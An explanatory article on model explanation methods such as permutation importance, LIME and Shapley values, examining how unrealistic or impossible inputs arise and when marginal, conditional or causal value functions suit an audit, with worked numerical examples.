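# Off-manifold and impossible data points in model explanation: when they help an audit and when they mislead

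## Where unrealistic data points come from in explanations

Model explanation is the branch of machine learning that studies why a trained model makes the predictions it does. The model may score loan applicants, flag hospital patients for intensive care or label photographs. It takes in measurements called features, such as income, age or the brightness of each pixel, and returns a number or a category. Many models are too complicated for anyone to understand their predictions by inspecting their internal workings, so researchers have built tools that use the models' inputs and outputs instead. These tools often produce a feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction.

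Most attribution methods change some of the inputs and record how the output changes. The changed inputs often describe nothing that exists. For example, a tool may combine half of one loan applicant's data with half of another's, or cover part of a photograph with a grey patch. Some researchers argue that nobody should trust explanations based on such inputs. Others reply that the model's outputs on these inputs are facts about the model, and that an auditor may need them.

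### Why the model needs a value for every feature

A feature's contribution to a prediction depends on what the model would have returned without that feature. Most models can't compute this directly because they need a value for every feature. A credit model built on twenty features can't run on nineteen, so someone has to choose a value to put in place of the missing one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods that all simulate removing features. The methods differ in how they do this, which model behaviour they track and how they summarise the results as a score, but the unrealistic inputs come from the removal step.

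One solution is to train a new model without the feature and compare it with the original. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) did this in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* for a data set with ten yes-or-no features, and needed 1,024 separate models to cover every combination of features. The comparison also describes models that nobody deployed, while a rejected applicant wants to know about the model that rejected her. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2020), in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement*, argue that the explanation should use only that model. Most methods therefore keep the model and invent the missing values.

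### What four common methods put in the gap

Permutation importance is the loss of accuracy when the analyst shuffles one feature's values across the data set:

importance of feature j = (average error with column j shuffled) − (average error on the real data)

Shuffling feature j gives each row another row's value for j and leaves its other features unchanged. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children as one possible result. They also plot the effect for two features with a correlation of 0.95, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The real points lie near the diagonal of the square, and shuffling moves some of them far from it. The problem is starker in the analysis of gamma-ray telescope images, where one feature, density, is defined as the logarithm of an image's size divided by the product of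 its width and length. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) cites this feature in a warning about shuffling, since a row with a shuffled density no longer satisfies this definition.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. For tabular data, according to Covert and colleagues, LIME replaces a removed category with a different one and, by default, a removed number with a draw from a different band of that feature's values. It makes each draw separately, so a new age can be inconsistent with a new length of employment. For photographs, LIME replaces patches with a default value such as grey.

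SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) fills in missing values from other rows of the data. Its standard implementation takes all the missing values from one row, so the input mixes the applicant's values with somebody else's. Frye and colleagues show that keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling the gaps from other digits produces a speckled shape that nobody would write. A related method, Quantitative Input Influence, draws each missing value from the data separately, which also breaks the links among the filled-in values. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that separate draws make the problem worse, although the analysts in its study rated explanations of this type the clearest.

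Occlusion, a method for image classifiers, sets the pixels in one region to zero and records how much the score for a label changes. Other image methods blur the region instead. Some methods take every missing value from one fixed reference case, such as the average applicant. That case may itself be impossible, since the average of a yes-or-no feature usually lies between yes and no.

### The data manifold and three grades of unreality

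Each value in a spliced row came from a real case, so every feature looks ordinary on its own, but the combination can be unrealistic. The data manifold is the region of input space where real data lie, given how the features depend on one another. An off-manifold point is an input outside that region.

Frye and colleagues make the idea precise by supposing that a few hidden quantities, d of them, determine the n features, give or take a little noise. Real data can then vary in only d directions, and the features satisfy n − d equations. Splicing two rows together generally breaks those equations. In a data set on abalone, a shellfish, the features include four weights and three lengths, all tightly correlated, so real animals occupy only a thin region of that seven-dimensional space.

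When an input is far from the training data, the model has to extrapolate, and the training data does little to constrain its output. Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in a well-known set of 506 Boston housing records, where the average house value is about 22.5 on the data set's scale. They fitted a linear regression with interaction terms and explained it with SHAP. For one house with a recorded value of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, SHAP gave the tax feature an attribution of 448. One of the invented rows used to calculate that figure had a prediction of −1000. Borgonovo and colleagues judged the overall effect to be low for a neural network and a random forest on the same data, though shuffling still inflated the network's importance score for one feature by about 300 per cent. The amount an off-manifold point distorts an explanation therefore depends on the model as well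 as the point.

In *Variable importance without impossible data*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023) distinguish unrealistic inputs by degree, from unlikely to physically impossible to logically impossible.

- Unlikely: a criminal defendant with the youngest age in the file and the greatest number of prior arrests, or a Boston district with both many large lots and high crime.
- Physically impossible: a patient whose systolic blood pressure lies below the diastolic. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, use this example for the grade.
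- Logically impossible: a person whose birth date follows the graduation date. Someone who lives in both Idaho and Los Angeles County belongs here too, as does a hospital record whose minimum and maximum oxygen levels differ although another field says that staff took a single reading.

The distinction between physical and logical impossibility is not entirely clear, since one could argue that systolic pressure is the higher reading by definition. For most purposes, it is enough to call an off-manifold point impossible if either physics or logic rules it out.

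A program can test for some logical contradictions, for instance by checking that graduation comes after birth. Telling unlikely combinations from impossible ones is much harder. Some algorithms flag inputs as out of distribution, but Mase and colleagues hold that no reliable method can find the exact boundary of a distribution's support, the set of values it can produce. A sample cannot settle the matter, because a combination missing from 506 housing records may be impossible or may describe a district that nobody happened to record. Cohort Shapley, the method Mase and colleagues propose, avoids the question by using only observed rows.

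### Shapley values and the value function

The choice of invented values is easiest to study in Shapley values, which come from game theory. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing what a team has earned among its members. In model explanation the features take the place of the members, and the analyst reveals them one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the model's output at the moment of its reveal. That change depends on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features can be revealed. For n features,

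φ_j = Σ ( s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature j, and s is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. The value function v is the rule for assigning the model an output when only some features are known. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the prediction minus v(∅), the value when no features are known.

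Shapley showed that only this formula satisfies four conditions, one of which is that equal contributors get equal shares. These conditions do not specify v. Mase and colleagues trace the important differences between Shapley-based methods to the choice of v, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says this choice is often the most consequential in the calculation.

A value function needs a reference distribution, the distribution from which the values of the unknown features are drawn. Write f for the model, x for the case in question, X for a case drawn from the data, and R for the features outside S. With E for an average, the two common versions are

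marginal: v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) )

conditional: v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S )

The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from any case in the data. The conditional version uses only cases that share the known values, which keeps the combination realistic. Mase and colleagues (2020) describe the marginal calculation as changing some of the case's values, and the conditional one as changing what is known about the case by hiding some values. The conditional version is harder to use in practice because, with many features or continuous ones, few or no rows match the known values exactly, and analysts therefore have to estimate the conditional distribution.

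Specialists disagree about which version of Shapley values is the norm. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), from the same month, describes the marginal version as dominant and notes that the most common software uses it.

The most confusing term is "interventional", which papers use in two senses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) apply it to the marginal value function, where the analyst sets some of the model's inputs without affecting the rest. Other researchers mean an intervention in the world, where changing someone's education would also change their income. *Feature Attribution in Directed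 Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes a causal Shapley value of this kind, which requires prior knowledge of what causes what. The two senses coincide when no feature influences another.

The plainer names "marginal", "conditional" and "causal" avoid the clash in terminology. A marginal Shapley value draws values for the unknown features independently of the known ones. A conditional Shapley value draws them given the known ones. A causal Shapley value draws them according to how they would respond if someone changed the known ones in the world.

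### A worked example with one impossible row

Mase and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. Three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each take the value 0 or 1. Seven of the eight combinations occur equally often, and (1,1,0) cannot occur. In a bank's customer file, for instance, the features could indicate whether a customer has a savings account (x₁), a current account (x₂) and two or more products of any kind (x₃). A customer with both accounts has at least two products, so (1,1,0) is impossible, but each of the other combinations could describe a customer.

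The model is f = x₁·x₂·(1 − x₃). It returns 1 at (1,1,0), which is impossible for a customer, and 0 at every other point. The case to explain is (0,0,0).

For any set of known features, the conditional calculation averages f over the real rows that match the target on those features. Since f is 0 on every real row, each average is 0, and so are all three conditional Shapley values.

The marginal calculation keeps the target's known values and fills in the others from each of the seven rows in turn.

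| Known features | Inputs to the model | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the seven real rows | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | (0, x₂, x₃) | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | (x₁, 0, x₃) | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | (x₁, x₂, 0) | 1/7 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | (0, 0, x₃) | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | (0, x₂, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | (x₁, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The product is 0 whenever x₁ or x₂ keeps its target value of 0. When no feature is known, the model runs only on real rows and again returns 0. When only x₃ is known, the method holds x₃ at 0 and takes the pair (x₁, x₂) from each of the seven rows. Six of these pairs contain at least one 0, so the model returns 0 for them. The row (1,1,1) gives the pair (1,1). Combined with x₃ = 0, this pair makes (1,1,0), the impossible customer, for which the model returns 1. The average over the seven inputs is therefore 1/7.

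There are six orders in which to reveal the features, and the output moves in only two of them:

- In the order x₃, x₁, x₂, the value goes from 0 up to 1/7, back to 0, and stays there. The feature x₃ gains 1/7 and x₁ loses 1/7.
- In the order x₃, x₂, x₁, x₃ again gains 1/7, and x₂ loses 1/7.

Averaging over all six orders gives

φ₁ = (−1/7) / 6 = −1/42

φ₂ = (−1/7) / 6 = −1/42

φ₃ = (1/7 + 1/7) / 6 = 1/21

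The three values sum to 0, as they must, because the target's prediction and the average prediction are both 0.

Both calculations are correct. The marginal values reflect the model's rule that, when x₃ is 0, setting x₁ and x₂ both to 1 raises the output to 1. This rule never applies to a real person. The conditional values reflect the model's outputs for people who can exist, and those outputs are all the same. The dispute over unrealistic data points is about whether an explanation should mention such rules.

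The disagreement disappears if (1,1,0) becomes an ordinary row and all eight rows are equally likely, because the features are then independent. Mase and colleagues also work through this case, and both value functions give Shapley values of −1/12, −1/12 and 1/24. The disagreement widens if the method draws every unknown feature separately from the original seven rows. Each of x₁ and x₂ equals 1 in three of the seven rows, so the pair (1,1) has probability 9/49, compared with 7/49 under joint draws. Even when no feature is known, the method draws the impossible customer with probability 27/343, or about 8 per cent. The calculation therefore starts from an average prediction above 0, although the model returns 0 for every real customer.

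With a different model on the same seven rows, the conditional values look odd instead. The model f = x₁ − 2x₂ does not use x₃, so the marginal Shapley value of x₃ is 0, but its conditional Shapley value is 2/63. The average prediction is −3/7 over all seven rows and −1/3 over the three rows with x₃ = 0, so learning x₃ first raises the expected output by 2/21, and x₃ comes first in a third of the orders. In the bank's file, a customer with fewer than two products is less likely to have either account, and the conditional value of x₃ reflects that information even though the model does not use x₃.

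## Choosing the question: what the model learned, or how the system behaves

In the bank's customer file, the conditional calculation credited a feature the model does not use. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats such credit as a mistake. Frye and colleagues defend it because the unused feature carries information about the features the model does use. Other researchers think each side has the right answer to a different question. If so, an auditor has to decide which question to ask before choosing a value function, and some questions are hard to classify.

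### Setting the inputs by hand

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real attributes from the inputs that record them. For example, the number in the income field of a bank's program normally matches the loan applicant's real income, but an analyst can change the number without changing her income. Changing it also has no effect on the number in the savings field, even though the applicant's real income may affect her savings.

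On this view, anyone who asks what causes the program's output is asking about the fields. When the analyst sets some of them, the others keep the joint distribution they had before. Averaging the output over that distribution gives the marginal value function. Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning uses "do" for a value that somebody sets, as opposed to one that somebody observes. With Y for the model's output, the result is

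E( Y | do(X_S = x_S) ) = E( f(x_S, X_R) )

The derivation requires only one causal fact, that the inputs cause the output. The analyst doesn't have to know whether income affects savings in the world.

The conditional value function suits someone guessing the output from partial knowledge. A person who learns that an applicant has a high income will also expect high savings and adjust the expected score for both. Janzing and colleagues object that this credits income with the effect of savings.

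Their example has two features that are always equal. Half of the cases are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The model is f = x₁, so it does not use x₂. For the case (1,1), the two value functions are as follows.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x₂ is the sole known feature. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output is 1. The marginal version draws x₁ from all the data, where it is 0 half the time, so the expected output is 1/2. In the conditional version, x₂ adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average credit is 1/4. The feature the model uses, x₁, also gets 1/4. The marginal version gives 1/2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, but only by running the model on (0,1), an input that cannot occur.

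Janzing and colleagues explain that giving credit to x₂ does not break Shapley's condition that a member who never adds anything gets nothing. That condition, one of Shapley's four, applies to the value function, and x₂ does add something under the conditional value function. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a stricter requirement, the Dummy axiom, which applies to the model itself. As Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) state it in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a feature must get zero credit if changing it never changes the output, whatever the values of the other features. Marginal Shapley values satisfy this axiom, but conditional ones can violate it.

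Lundberg and Lee, who created SHAP, defined it with the conditional average and used the marginal average as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the marginal average is the right quantity, so in their view, researchers who bring SHAP closer to the conditional average are making it worse.

### Two models that agree on every real case

The Dummy axiom's condition "whatever the values of the other features" includes combinations that never occur. Suppose the only real inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), and someone replaces the model f = x₁ with g = x₂. The two models agree on both inputs, so nobody being scored would notice the change. Yet under the marginal values all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂, while the conditional values stay at 1/4 each.

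Frye and colleagues prove a general version of this. If n − d equations relate the n features of real data, an analyst can rewrite each equation as an expression that equals zero on that data. Adding one of these expressions to any of the model's n inputs changes the model's formula but not its output on real cases. Every model therefore belongs to an n(n − d)-dimensional family of models that give the same outputs on real data. These models all have the same conditional Shapley values, but their marginal Shapley values can differ.

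A developer could use this to hide a model's dependence on sex. If the other features determine a person's sex, the developer can replace the sex input with a formula that computes sex from them. The new model makes the same decisions, but its marginal Shapley value for sex is zero. Frye and colleagues approximated this case with US census data. They trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. The second network's marginal value for sex was zero, while the conditional values were similar for both networks.

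This is all consistent with Janzing and colleagues' argument. The second network does not use the number in the sex field, so its marginal value of zero is correct. But it would be a mistake to treat the zero as evidence that the network's predictions no longer depend on information about sex.

Frye and colleagues also argue that splicing is a poor way to study even the model's formula. A controlled study varies one factor and keeps the other conditions steady, whereas splicing makes the model extrapolate. For example, the huge attribution for the tax feature in the Boston housing regression is calculated correctly from the regression's formula, but it combines outputs for plausible houses with outputs for absurd ones, and someone who sees only the attribution can't separate the two. This objection is weaker for a model that extrapolates sensibly, whereas the equivalence result applies to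 any model.

### What conditional values measure

Frye and colleagues give conditional values a precise meaning when the model is as good as possible. Suppose that the model's predicted probability for a label y equals the true probability given all the features. Then

v(S) = E( p(y | X) | X_S = x_S ) = p(y | x_S)

The last expression is the probability of the label given only the known features, and the model no longer appears in it. A feature gets credit for helping to predict the label.

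Frye and colleagues checked this with a survey of drug consumption. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict whether people had used LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had used ecstasy. With so few features, the researchers could sample the conditional distributions directly from the data. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 2¹⁰ subsets of the features and used these forests' accuracies as a second value function. The Shapley values from retraining agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest.

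Conditional values have a useful interpretation, but it is mostly about the data. Two very accurate models would get nearly the same explanation, even if one had a dangerous flaw that only unusual inputs could reveal. For a less accurate model, conditional values reflect both the relationships among the features and the model's own errors.

### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data". In one example, they used health survey records for 25,535 Americans to fit a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index.

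In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average, so body mass index, which the model doesn't use, gets zero. The conditional calculation gives it credit because it is correlated with features in the model, and including it reduces the relative importance of those features. A conditional explanation therefore depends on which features the analyst lists, including features outside the model. Chen and colleagues see this as useful for detecting bias, since a model may depend on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find stand-ins for such a feature.

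Their main case for conditional values uses measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus random noise, so they knew which genes were the causes. They fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Then they ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. At each position in the ranking, the conditional values had recovered more of the causal genes than the marginal values had. Both did better than a random order.

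This result occurs because the lasso can drop a causal gene and keep a correlated one in its place, which makes the dropped gene's marginal value zero. Conditional values give some of the credit back to the dropped gene. They also give credit to correlated genes that have no effect, so they produce a better list of candidates for laboratory tests but don't show which genes are causes.

Chen and colleagues did about as well by replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that shares weight among correlated features, and using marginal values. Estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds. An analyst who wants to learn about the data may therefore do better to choose a suitable model than to compute a harder explanation.

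Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for most other uses, including explanations for loan applicants. In an experiment with loan data, marginal values worked better for applicants.

Chen and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues (2020) see the two versions as an irreconcilable problem for Shapley-based explanations. Shapley values appeal largely because they are unique, and analysts lose that uniqueness if they must first choose a value function. Chen and colleagues reply that each version is meaningful in its proper context. That is a good reply when the question is clear, but the objection still applies to any report that gives a feature's "importance" without naming the value function. In such a report, a bank could use whichever version gives sex the smaller value.

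### When one feature changes another

The argument for marginal values sets aside the effects of real attributes on one another. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, want explanations to include those effects. Their value function is

causal: v(S) = E( f(x_S, X_R) | do(X_S = x_S) )

Here "do" refers to the attributes in the world, not to the input fields.

Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, although the season affects the temperature. They explain its predictions for two days at 13°C, one in winter and one in autumn. The marginal explanations are identical, but 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. To see how causal values reflect this, suppose that the average temperature is 12°C over the year, 5°C in winter and 15°C in autumn, and that the model predicts 100 more rentals for each extra degree.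 Its prediction for both days is then 100 rentals above average.

| Day | Version | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | marginal | 0 | +100 |
| Winter | causal | −350 | +450 |
| Autumn | marginal | 0 | +100 |
| Autumn | causal | +150 | −50 |

For the winter day, setting the season first lowers the expected number of rentals by 700, and then setting the temperature raises it by 800. If the temperature is set first, it adds 100 and the season adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives −350 for the season and +450 for the temperature. Some researchers would use only the order that puts causes before their effects, which gives −700 and +800. Heskes and colleagues think which approach is preferable may depend on the context.

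Conditional values would match the causal ones here, because the season affects the temperature. They differ when two features share a cause. Suppose a model predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea (a breathing disorder) and ignores obesity. If a genetic trait causes both conditions and neither affects the other, changing a person's weight would not change the apnoea, so obesity has a causal value of zero but a nonzero conditional value. If obesity and apnoea instead worsen each other, obesity has a nonzero causal value too. The same data could come from either situation, so the analyst has to supply the causal assumptions.

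Causal values don't guarantee realistic inputs either. An intervention that changes someone's weight but not their apnoea may produce a combination rarely seen in real patients.

### Watson's rule and its limits

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, turns these arguments into a rule. He separates model-level questions, about how the output depends on the inputs whatever inputs occur in the world, from system-level questions, about the model as used in a world where features depend on one another. He denies that any of the three reference distributions is better in general, and assigns them as follows:

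- Marginal values suit model-level audits and some validation, where the analyst wants to know what the model has learned. An impossible case such as a teenage grandmother may not matter, because the aim is to trace the model's decision boundary. Regulators may also want to know how a model in use handles cases outside the real data.
- Conditional values suit system-level validation, where the analyst does not want to penalise a model for extrapolating badly. They are most useful when the analyst can estimate the joint distribution well and the causal relationships are unknown or hard to apply, as with the pixels of an image.
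- Causal values suit scientific discovery and advice about what to change. Analysts almost never have complete causal knowledge, so Watson uses a rough ordering, such as age and sex before income and savings, and those before credit.

Watson applied all three versions to a model that predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. For the 10% of patients with the worst predictions, total cholesterol often had a large marginal value but almost no conditional or causal value, because it is closely correlated with the other cholesterol measurements. The large marginal value reflects the weight the regression puts on total cholesterol, but a doctor shouldn't rely on it to decide what to treat.

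Validation appears on both sides of Watson's rule, and the choice depends on which inputs the model will receive in use. If a hospital's future patients will resemble those in the training data, the model's behaviour on other inputs matters little, and conditional values are appropriate. But typing errors, a new patient population or deliberate manipulation could produce combinations of inputs unlike those in the training data. The model's output for those combinations is then part of the system's behaviour, so a validator has reason to examine it.

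Watson recommends marginal values for audits, but in his own audit of a model of criminal risk scores, race received more credit under causal values, because marginal values capture only its direct effect. An auditor may also care about proxies, features that carry information about another feature, as a postcode does about race. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test for this, in which a second model is trained to predict a person's protected group from the audited model's Shapley values for that person's features. If the second model does better than chance, the audited model handles the groups differently. The test can work even when race gets no credit, because the groups may differ in the credit that other features receive.

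Researchers also disagree about how to advise loan applicants, with Chen and colleagues preferring marginal values and Watson preferring causal ones. Marginal values suit someone who can change one input without changing the others, but a real applicant who takes a better-paid job may also change her savings and length of employment, which causal values can take into account.

In unclear cases, the analyst can use a test suggested by the equivalence result of Frye and colleagues and ask whether the explanation should change if the owner replaced the model with one that gives the same output in every real case. An engineer who expects unfamiliar inputs should want it to change, because the two models may behave differently on those inputs, and marginal values can reveal a difference. If an auditor wants to know whether current decisions carry information about sex, the explanation should stay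 the same, which points to conditional values. If the question is about changing something in the world, the analyst needs causal values and the assumptions they require.

### The case against impossible data for any question

Mase and colleagues reject this division. They mainly want to explain a particular decision by a particular algorithm, such as refusing a loan, and to detect when the algorithm relies on features that have no causal effect. Under Watson's rule, much of this would count as a model-level audit, so impossible inputs would be allowed. Mase and colleagues hold that users cannot trust an explanation of a decision that uses impossible inputs.

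Their argument depends on the difference between the effects of a cause and the causes of an effect. An analyst can easily find out what changing one input would do by running the model. Explaining why the model gave a particular output is harder, because many different changes could have altered it. Mase and colleagues compare this to a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes. An issue that lost her 11,000 votes seems to explain the defeat, but less so if there were ten such issues. Someone has to decide which alternatives are worth considering, and Mase and colleagues exclude those that could not happen. If only (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) are possible, then in the case (0,1) nobody can change x₁ alone, so that change should not count towards the importance of x₁.

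This is a good argument about explanations for the person who received the decision. It is weaker against an auditor who is testing the formula, and Mase and colleagues accept that an analyst can directly compute the effect of changing an input. They also doubt that any competition between methods could settle the definition of importance, because there are no known true attributions to compare the results with.

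Another of their examples suggests that marginal values don't describe the model alone. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance of measles to people who are exposed and not immunised, 3 per cent to people who are exposed and immunised, and zero to everyone else. Exposure is the more important feature in a population where almost everyone is unexposed and unimmunised, but immunisation is more important where almost everyone is exposed and immunised, even though the model is the same. Marginal Shapley values also average over a population, so two banks that use the same model can get different values for the same applicant.

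Borgonovo and colleagues go further and call unrestricted shuffling flawed, without limiting the claim to particular questions. They test it on an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, in which the features x₁ and x₂ each have a weight of 1. They define the true importance of x₁ as the loss when each row receives a new value of x₁ that fits its other features. This is 0.167 when x₁ and x₂ are independent, and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. With the correlated features, unrestricted shuffling still gave values close to the independent case for a linear regression and a neural network, and higher values for a random forest.

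The result for the linear regression isn't clearly an error. The true relationship is linear and the regression fits it almost perfectly, so its outputs on the shuffled rows should be nearly right. The weight on x₁ is the same whether or not x₁ is correlated with x₂, and the shuffled score reflects that. Correlation reduces the information x₁ adds beyond x₂, which the restricted measure is designed to capture. The forest's higher values are better evidence against shuffling, since nothing in the true relationship explains the increase. The experiment therefore supports a warning about models that extrapolate badly, but it judges the scores by a standard that already assumes a particular meaning of importance.

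### Stating the kind of relevance and the decision

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, ask analysts to begin by saying what it would mean for a feature to be irrelevant. Their definitions give different answers for the two identical features in the example from Janzing and colleagues. Suppose that the true label also equals x₁:

- Functional relevance: x₂ is irrelevant, because changing it never changes f.
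- Statistical relevance on its own: x₂ is relevant, because it predicts the label perfectly.
- Statistical relevance given the other features: x₂ is irrelevant, because x₁ already supplies the same information. By this definition, x₁ is irrelevant too.
- Predictive relevance: x₂ is irrelevant if a model trained without it can be equally accurate, and so is x₁.
- Causal relevance: the data cannot settle this, since the answer depends on what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the attribute.

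The conditional Shapley value of 1/4 averages over two of these situations, one where x₂ comes first and is informative, and one where it comes second and adds nothing. Raskutti and colleagues warn against comparing methods in benchmarks unless the methods target the same kind of relevance. Experiments by Chen and colleagues show why, since a test that changes one input at a time favours marginal values, while a search for causes among correlated genes favours methods that spread credit among them.

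The explanation also depends on the comparison group. An applicant might ask why her credit score is below average, or why it is average when she expected a high one. Watson chooses the comparison cases according to the user's aims. He imagines two diabetes patients with identical data, one unwilling to give up carbohydrates and the other unwilling to give up fat. Using different comparison groups, he gives body mass index a value of 94.9 and blood pressure 29.2 for one patient, and 42.6 and 66.9 for the other. This flexibility is reasonable for advice, but in an audit it would let someone search for a convenient result, so the auditor should fix the comparison group in advance.

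*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) judges an explanation by how much it improves a decision. The analyst specifies the possible actions, the unknown facts, their prior probabilities and the payoff for each outcome. For example, a doctor considering a biopsy might get a payoff of 1 if it finds the disease, 0 if it was unnecessary and a value in between for skipping it.

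Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the features and the prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can help real people only by making that information easier to use. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. Their method could compare reference distributions by giving marginal values to some decision-makers and conditional values to others.

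The following table matches common questions to reference distributions.

| Question | Reference distribution | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs does the model's formula respond to? | Marginal | Bad extrapolation can dominate the result |
| How might the model handle unfamiliar combinations of inputs? | Marginal, with a separate look at the outputs | An average can hide individual failures |
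| What drives the model's predictions on the kind of cases it was trained on? | Conditional | Features that the model does not use can get credit |
| Which features carry information about the outcome? | Conditional, with an accurate model | Information does not imply causation |
| Which parts of an image support a label? | Conditional | The joint distribution of pixels is hard to estimate |
| Do the model's predictions carry information about a protected attribute? | Conditional, or a comparison of explanations between groups | A zero marginal value does not rule this out |
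| What should a person change to get a different result? | Causal | The answer depends on causal assumptions |
| What causes the outcome in the world? | Causal | A model's predictions may not follow the real causes |
| Why did this person get this decision, considering only cases that exist? | Conditional, using observed rows only | Few rows may resemble the person |

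## Checking whether unrealistic data points distort the result

An auditor who has chosen marginal values or permutation importance still needs to check how much the result depends on unrealistic rows. In the Boston housing data, such rows ruined the explanation of a regression but barely affected that of a random forest, so the auditor can't tell from the choice of method how much they matter. The auditor can run five checks, starting with the one that takes the least work. Most of the checks need the invented rows, so the auditor should save them.

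### Count the rows that break a known rule

The auditor writes down rules that every real case must satisfy and counts the invented rows that break them. Two such rules, based on examples from Mase and colleagues, are that a patient's average blood oxygen can't be below the minimum and that a house's latitude and longitude shouldn't place it in a lake. The auditor should also run the rules on the real rows, since data-entry errors break rules too.

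A count of impossible rows needs a sensible denominator. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, note that testing the importance of pregnancy in a model that also uses sex means asking about pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Suppose a file has 1,000 patients, half of them men, and 40 of the women are pregnant. After the pregnancy column is shuffled, about 20 men are recorded as pregnant. They make up 2 per cent of all rows, but half of the rows that record a pregnancy.

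Even a few impossible inputs can distort the result substantially. In the bank customer file example, only one of the 42 spliced inputs in the marginal calculation is impossible, yet it produces all three nonzero Shapley values. A high count can be harmless if the model doesn't use the features that clash. The count also misses inputs that break a rule nobody wrote down, as well as combinations that are merely very unlikely.

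### Train a classifier to tell invented rows from real ones

A classifier can pick up relationships that the auditor didn't think of. The auditor mixes equal numbers of real and invented rows, trains the classifier on some of them and reports its accuracy on the rest. An accuracy of 50 per cent means the classifier can't distinguish real rows from invented ones.

An example gives a sense of scale. Take two features that each follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.95. The gap between them, x₁ − x₂, has these standard deviations:

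real rows: √(2 × (1 − 0.95)) ≈ 0.32

after shuffling one feature: √2 ≈ 1.41

About half of the shuffled rows have a gap of more than 0.95, which is three standard deviations in the real data. Only about 0.3 per cent of real rows have a gap that large.

A classifier that uses only the gap does best with a cut-off of about 0.56. It correctly identifies 69 per cent of the shuffled rows and 92 per cent of the real ones, for an accuracy of 81 per cent. Half the shuffled rows in this data set lie where real rows almost never do, so an accuracy well below 100 per cent does not show that shuffled rows are realistic. The accuracy is no higher because many shuffled rows have a small gap by chance.

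Accuracy near 50 per cent may only mean that the classifier is weak, so the auditor should first test it on rows with a known fault. High accuracy may come from something harmless, such as a relationship between two features that the model ignores. The classifier uses only the inputs, so it can't show whether the model behaves badly on them.

### Compare the model's outputs on both sets of rows

Borgonovo and colleagues plot the distribution of a model's predictions before and after shuffling a feature. When they shuffled the share of land zoned for large lots in the Boston regression, the predictions had a long tail of extreme values. The tail shrank when each new value had to fit the rest of its row.

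A wider distribution doesn't prove that the model is wrong. If the model in the correlation example is f = x₁ − x₂, the standard deviation of its output rises from 0.32 to 1.41 even when the formula is right for every possible input.

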